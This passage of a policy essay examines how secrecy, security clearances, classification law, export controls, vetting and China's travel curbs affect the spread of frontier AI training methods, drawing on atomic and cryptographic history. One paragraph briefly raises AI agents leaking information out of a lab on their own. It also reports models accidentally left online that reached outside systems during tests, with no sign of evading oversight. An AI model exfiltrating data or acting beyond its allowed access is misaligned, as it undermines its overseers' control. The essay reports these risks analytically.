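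Anthropic's staff has also grown while Claude has taken on more of the research. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, and its research and engineering staff had been growing fast, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. More people may therefore know its methods, even if each knows a smaller part. But a company can automate a rising share of its work while still growing, so the current headcount is weak evidence of how many people Anthropic will need later. In thezvi's reading, the registration statement says that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI systems improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

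Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote on some matters. thezvi explains that a trust can choose most of the company's directors, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. The employees' votes depend mostly on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so automating their work wouldn't remove those votes immediately. But employees can't overrule the trust without the founders, and their vote is a weaker check on the founders.

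AI systems that do research would create their own security problems. One system might hold information that is now divided among ten teams, so a thief who copied it, or an employee who got it to reveal that information, could bypass every compartment at once. An AI agent might also send information outside the laboratory on its own. NDTV reports that an error left four of Anthropic's models connected to the internet during tests, and that they reached real outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade oversight.

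Davidson and colleagues want safeguards in place before companies can do without most of their staff. They propose training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and making sure more than a few people know about and can use the most capable systems. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic partly achieves the last of these. But Anthropic agreed to give METR this access, whereas it gives its own researchers access because it still needs them to do the work.

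## Whether security clearances and classification could stop the flow

A company can dismiss or sue an employee who gives away its methods. The US government can prosecute people who disclose classified information, and it can require some people with access to secrets to submit their writing for approval for life. If it classified the most advanced AI research, someone who described a training method to a rival might go to prison. But most of that research belongs to private companies, and the government has no general power to classify it.

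### What the government can classify

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify information only if it is owned by, controlled by, or produced by or for the government. They must also expect its disclosure to damage national security. A training recipe that Anthropic's staff developed with the company's own money normally doesn't meet the first condition, even if it would be very useful to a hostile state.

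Under the security rules for government contractors, a company's own research can become classified in two ways. It may incorporate classified information the company already received, or the government may first acquire a proprietary interest in it. Officials could therefore buy rights in a training method and classify it. But that would do little about researchers who had already learned the method and joined a rival, because they never promised the government to keep it secret.

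A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. To get one, researchers need a federal agency or a contractor with classified work to sponsor them, and their job must require the access. A laboratory therefore couldn't use clearances just to have the government vet all its staff.

Some laboratories already do classified work under contract. Until Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Claude was one of the few language models the Defense Department allowed on its classified networks, according to Fortune (2026). Such a contract can cover the secret data that officers give the model and any version the company adapts with that data, but it doesn't classify how Anthropic trained the original model.

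A president who wanted more control could try the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that a literal reading of the Act appears to let the US government bring the development of human-level AI into one project under its direct control. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

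### Laws that reach private research

The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception to the ownership rule. It restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of their nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the Act applies no matter who produced it, even a physicist working alone at home. A model's detailed answer about bomb design might count as restricted data, but the method for training the model wouldn't.

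Congress could write a similar law for AI, but it would be harder to draft. In 1946, most people who knew how to build an atomic bomb had worked on a government project. Today, universities, hobbyists and foreign companies study how to train models efficiently, and many publish what they find.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work. When someone applies for a patent, the Patent Office can show the application to defence agencies and, if they object to publication, order the inventor to keep the invention secret. About 6,000 such orders were in force in 2022. The inventor can ask for compensation but may not disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad. AI laboratories can avoid these orders by not applying for patents on their methods, and they already have commercial reasons not to.

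Export controls apply to conversations inside a company. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Khawam and Schnabel, explains that when an American employer releases controlled technology to a foreign colleague in San Francisco, the law treats this as an export to that colleague's country. The article also describes how suddenly the controls can affect an AI company. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

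These rules don't restrict most job moves. An American researcher who takes a controlled method from OpenAI to Google hasn't exported anything. The rules also treat permanent residents like citizens. Mint reports that Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, is a lawful permanent resident, so his nationality wouldn't have triggered them.

### Free speech and lifetime secrecy agreements

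The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to stop people from publishing information they never promised to keep secret. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had written from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

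Courts have also treated computer code as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that export controls on encryption software violated the free speech rights of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls in the meantime. A law that barred researchers without clearances from publishing training code would face the same challenge.

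People who have signed a secrecy agreement have far fewer rights. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon in 1977 without first showing it to the agency, which broke his agreement. The government didn't claim that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all his earnings from it and upheld an order that he submit future writing for review.

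An AI researcher who signed such an agreement would probably have to submit any paper, memoir or conference talk about related work for review, even years after leaving. The reviewers can remove only classified material, but the wait alone could make a paper out of date. California's courts have refused to enforce very broad confidentiality terms between private parties, as in *Brown v. TGS Management*, but they would be unlikely to free someone from a promise to the federal government.

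### What cleared researchers could still pass on

A security clearance doesn't tie anyone to an employer. An employer with classified work can usually take over a new hire's existing clearance. Getting a new clearance takes months, so defence contractors compete for people who already have one. A clearance system might therefore encourage rivals to recruit from one another.

People may share classified information only with those who have both the right clearance and a need to know it for their work. A researcher who moved between two laboratories on the same government programme could therefore explain everything, and one laboratory's lead over the other would shrink as it does now. If the new laboratory had no part in the programme, the researcher would have to keep quiet but would still remember which experiments had failed.

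Classification would probably be most effective at reducing casual talk. An engineer who tells a friend at another company which approach worked currently risks being fired and sued, and might be more careful if the risk were a criminal trial. Classification would be less effective against people who have decided to disclose information. Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance when he copied a large number of National Security Agency documents and gave them to journalists in 2013.

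Clearances could also catch some would-be thieves before they got access. Investigators may examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use and interview friends and neighbours, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. A company can't easily check most of this. But investigators are better at finding debts and undisclosed contacts than a well-regarded scientist who believes another country should have the secret.

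### Whistleblowing about classified work

An employee who sees a danger in a classified project has fewer people to tell. Officials without the right clearance can't lawfully hear the details, and giving those details to a newspaper can be a crime. Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on legal advice from the Justice Department, at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine.

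Employers can also retaliate by targeting a whistleblower's clearance, since someone who loses it can't do the job. Federal law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a protected report. But after *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts rarely question an agency's judgement that a person is a security risk, so a whistleblower may struggle to prove that the revocation was retaliation.

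Most laboratory staff on a government project would be contractors. Since 2013, federal law has protected contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it exempts work for intelligence agencies. In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill to strengthen this protection by covering workers who refuse an order to break the law and addressing retaliation that a government official has asked a contractor to carry out. The bill would not let anyone give classified information to the press.

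Congress may find it harder to get answers from the companies. In November 2026 President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Directs Federal Contractors To Work With White House*. Contractors must also obey instructions to withhold material that he considers protected by executive privilege. The order is aimed at companies, and its effect on an employee who approaches Congress alone is less clear.

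In a government-run project, the president's officials would already know that the model existed, so an employee would add nothing by telling them. The employee would need to reach someone able to overrule the project's leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Staff could raise concerns through a dissent channel that required each concern to be resolved, and a surrogate would speak for staff so they could remain anonymous.

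She also suggests a weaker legal test that would protect employees who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, without requiring them to show a substantial and specific danger. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

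Even good channels for raising concerns may miss some objections. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't close to building an atomic bomb. He agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, and most of them didn't know for years that anyone had resigned over the project's purpose.

### What happened to atomic and cryptographic secrets

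The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a secret AI programme. At its peak it employed more than 100,000 people, and strict compartmentalisation kept most of them from knowing what they were making. But at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on regular seminars so that scientists could solve problems together.

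One of those scientists was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen. British security officers had cleared him despite reports of his communist past, and the Americans accepted their assurance. He had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941, and in 1945 he gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, independently did the same. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

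Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme. A congressional committee estimated in 1951 that it had saved at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, which implies a saving of about two to three years. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one. On these estimates, the gap might have been five and a half to seven years without spies, so espionage may have shortened it by about 27% to 43%. The historian Alex Wellerstein is more doubtful that espionage saved much time, because the Soviet Union was short of uranium and couldn't have tested a bomb until it had enough fuel.

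The Soviet Union would have caught up in any case, and it had other help. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked, and the American government published a general account of the project days later. American officials also overestimated their lead. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for one was mid-1953.

People also carried knowledge out of the Manhattan Project lawfully. Britain had sent scientists to work on it, and they still had what they had learned after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most American sharing of nuclear information with their government. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that tested a British bomb in 1952.

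Cryptography provides a test case in which no spies are known to have been involved. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that they might not need to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, which works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. Malcolm Williamson found another method in 1974.

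GCHQ's staff kept all this secret for more than two decades, until 1997, but outsiders worked it out within a few years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found Cocks's method a year later.

Some cryptographic secrets lasted longer. IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack codes, by 1974. The National Security Agency already knew about it and wanted IBM to keep it quiet, and IBM agreed. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990.

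| Secret | First known holder | Next known holder | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Plutonium bomb | United States, 1945 | Britain, 1952 | 7 years |
| Exchanging keys in public | GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Encryption with prime numbers | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | About 16 years |

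These cases probably make secrecy look weaker than it is, because historians can't count secrets that nobody has yet revealed or rediscovered. But rediscovery should be faster in AI, because thousands of well-paid researchers now look for better ways to train models, whereas very few people outside government studied cryptography in the early 1970s. Even so, if methods improve threefold a year, keeping them secret for two years would give the leader nine times the effective computing power of a rival with the same chips, compared with 1.4 times for four months.

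### The cost in time and people

New staff would have to wait for a clearance before they could do classified work. A Government Accountability Office report cited by Homeland Security Newswire put the average wait for a first Top Secret clearance at 206 days in early 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, against a goal of 114. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about 44% in 206 days and about 28% in 114, so the wait could make a recruit's methods out of date, as a long non-compete can. Interim clearances shorten the wait, but they give people access before their background checks are finished.

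Citizenship is a bigger obstacle. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold a clearance. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Khawam and Schnabel cite. Some of them were already citizens and others have since become citizens, so a clearance rule would exclude a smaller share, though laboratories don't publish figures.

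If 200 people knew a method and 30% of them weren't citizens, the company would have to move 60 people off the work. They would still remember the method and would have a new reason to leave, possibly for another country. In 1950, for example, the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communism. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

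In January 2026 eleven US senators urged the Energy Secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*). They argued that vetting wasn't enough, because Chinese law can force citizens to help the country's intelligence services. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission about Chinese efforts to tempt or coerce AI researchers into moving to China, but said that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped those efforts.

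### Vetting without classification

Khawam and Schnabel think a laboratory should vet people according to the harm they could do, regardless of nationality. For most employees, it would check only immigration status and whether they appear on official lists. For those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge, it would review regular travel to certain countries and continuing contacts and business ties there. The few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards would go through something closer to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

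Defence contractors and chipmakers have used technology control plans for decades to manage foreign employees' access. One proposal is to adapt these plans for AI by logging what employees ask an internal model and what it answers, because a model can produce controlled information that no stored file contains.

State law is one obstacle to vetting researchers. If a California employer hires another company to investigate a candidate, it must tell the candidate what the investigation covers and offer a copy of the report. This may show a suspected spy what investigators know. Khawam and Schnabel suggest the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation about access. That would keep the information from a spy, but it could also leave an innocent researcher unable to answer the accusation.

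The federal government has offered AI companies limited help with security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days. The help could include personnel vetting, intelligence about threats, and better protection for data centres. The memorandum doesn't require companies to accept the help, and it doesn't give their employees clearances. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the industry objected.

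Pressure for stronger security has grown since Alfozan's arrest. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case after the group's first meeting in October, though he didn't say that a state was behind it (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*). The group set up committees on reporting, infrastructure and law enforcement. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than leave it to the companies.

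Vetting of this kind could stop some spies and would cost much less than full clearances. It wouldn't stop a trustworthy researcher from accepting a better offer from a rival, which is the most common way for a method to spread.

### China's limits on travel

China has tried to keep its researchers at home by controlling their travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to go abroad. According to the report, carried by the Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people by their importance to the country and not only by rank or employer. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but rarely by people at private ones.

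On 15 September China introduced rules that allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, according to Sizov, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover.

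The limits may prevent some researchers from joining American laboratories or talking to their staff at conferences. They don't stop an engineer from moving from Alibaba to DeepSeek, so methods can still spread among Chinese companies. They also can't keep a method secret if a Chinese company publishes it with an open-weight model.

Travel limits can also drive people away. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers may leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important. Chinese researchers abroad may hesitate to return. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that China had done well at attracting talent back, but that "these might be one way journeys".

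### The argument over a single secret project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, made the best-known case for much stricter secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published that June. He argued that laboratories were guarding their algorithmic insights so badly that China would soon obtain them, and that the insights could be worth as much to it as a tenfold increase in chips. He wanted researchers to have clearances, work in secure buildings, accept constant monitoring and have much less freedom to leave. He expected the US government to take over the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028. He also thought a safe American lead would give the government project time to slow down if its systems became dangerous.

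Aschenbrenner is right that clearances alone wouldn't be enough, since cleared people can resign. But Americans generally have a right to quit their jobs, and a project that restricted it might struggle to recruit people who could earn millions elsewhere. Strict security could also slow the work. Suppose a leader's methods are twice as efficient as a rival's, the rival's improve threefold a year, and security rules make the leader's research a quarter slower than the rival's. The lead disappears after

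ln 2 / (0.25 × ln 3) ≈ 2.5 years

even if no secret ever gets out. The slowdown is a guess, but it doesn't have to be large to matter over several years.

Other critics worry more about what would happen if the secrecy worked. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued that merging the leading efforts would concentrate too much power in whoever controlled the merged project. Competing laboratories limit one another partly because people and ideas move between them. A classified project could cut off that movement and keep the public from learning what its models could do.

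The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on atomic energy, and private companies couldn't build nuclear power plants until Congress changed the law in 1954. Companies had been developing frontier AI for years before anyone proposed classifying it, so under a similar law the government would have to take the work away from them or choose which of them could continue.

A milder version of this argument has already begun over the classified tests that Trump's June 2026 executive order created for AI models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers may offer the government early access to such a model, and agencies test it before wider release, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The government produces these tests, so it can classify them without owning any of the companies' research. It also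 helps select "trusted partners" that can use a frontier model early, in a process that the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes as internal.

Officials have good reason to hide test questions that could help attackers or let developers train for them. But the government has also kept the wider framework from the public. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that outsiders can't judge whether the tests are any good, or learn which harmful abilities companies and agencies are already using. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted by Fortune (2026), says a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect anyone else.

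The government could try to prevent one company from being the only one with a secret method by clearing several companies and letting researchers move between them. Methods would then spread within the cleared group, much as they do among frontier laboratories today, while start-ups, universities and foreign researchers would lose access. Each additional company would make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but would also add people who could leak the method or sell it to another government.
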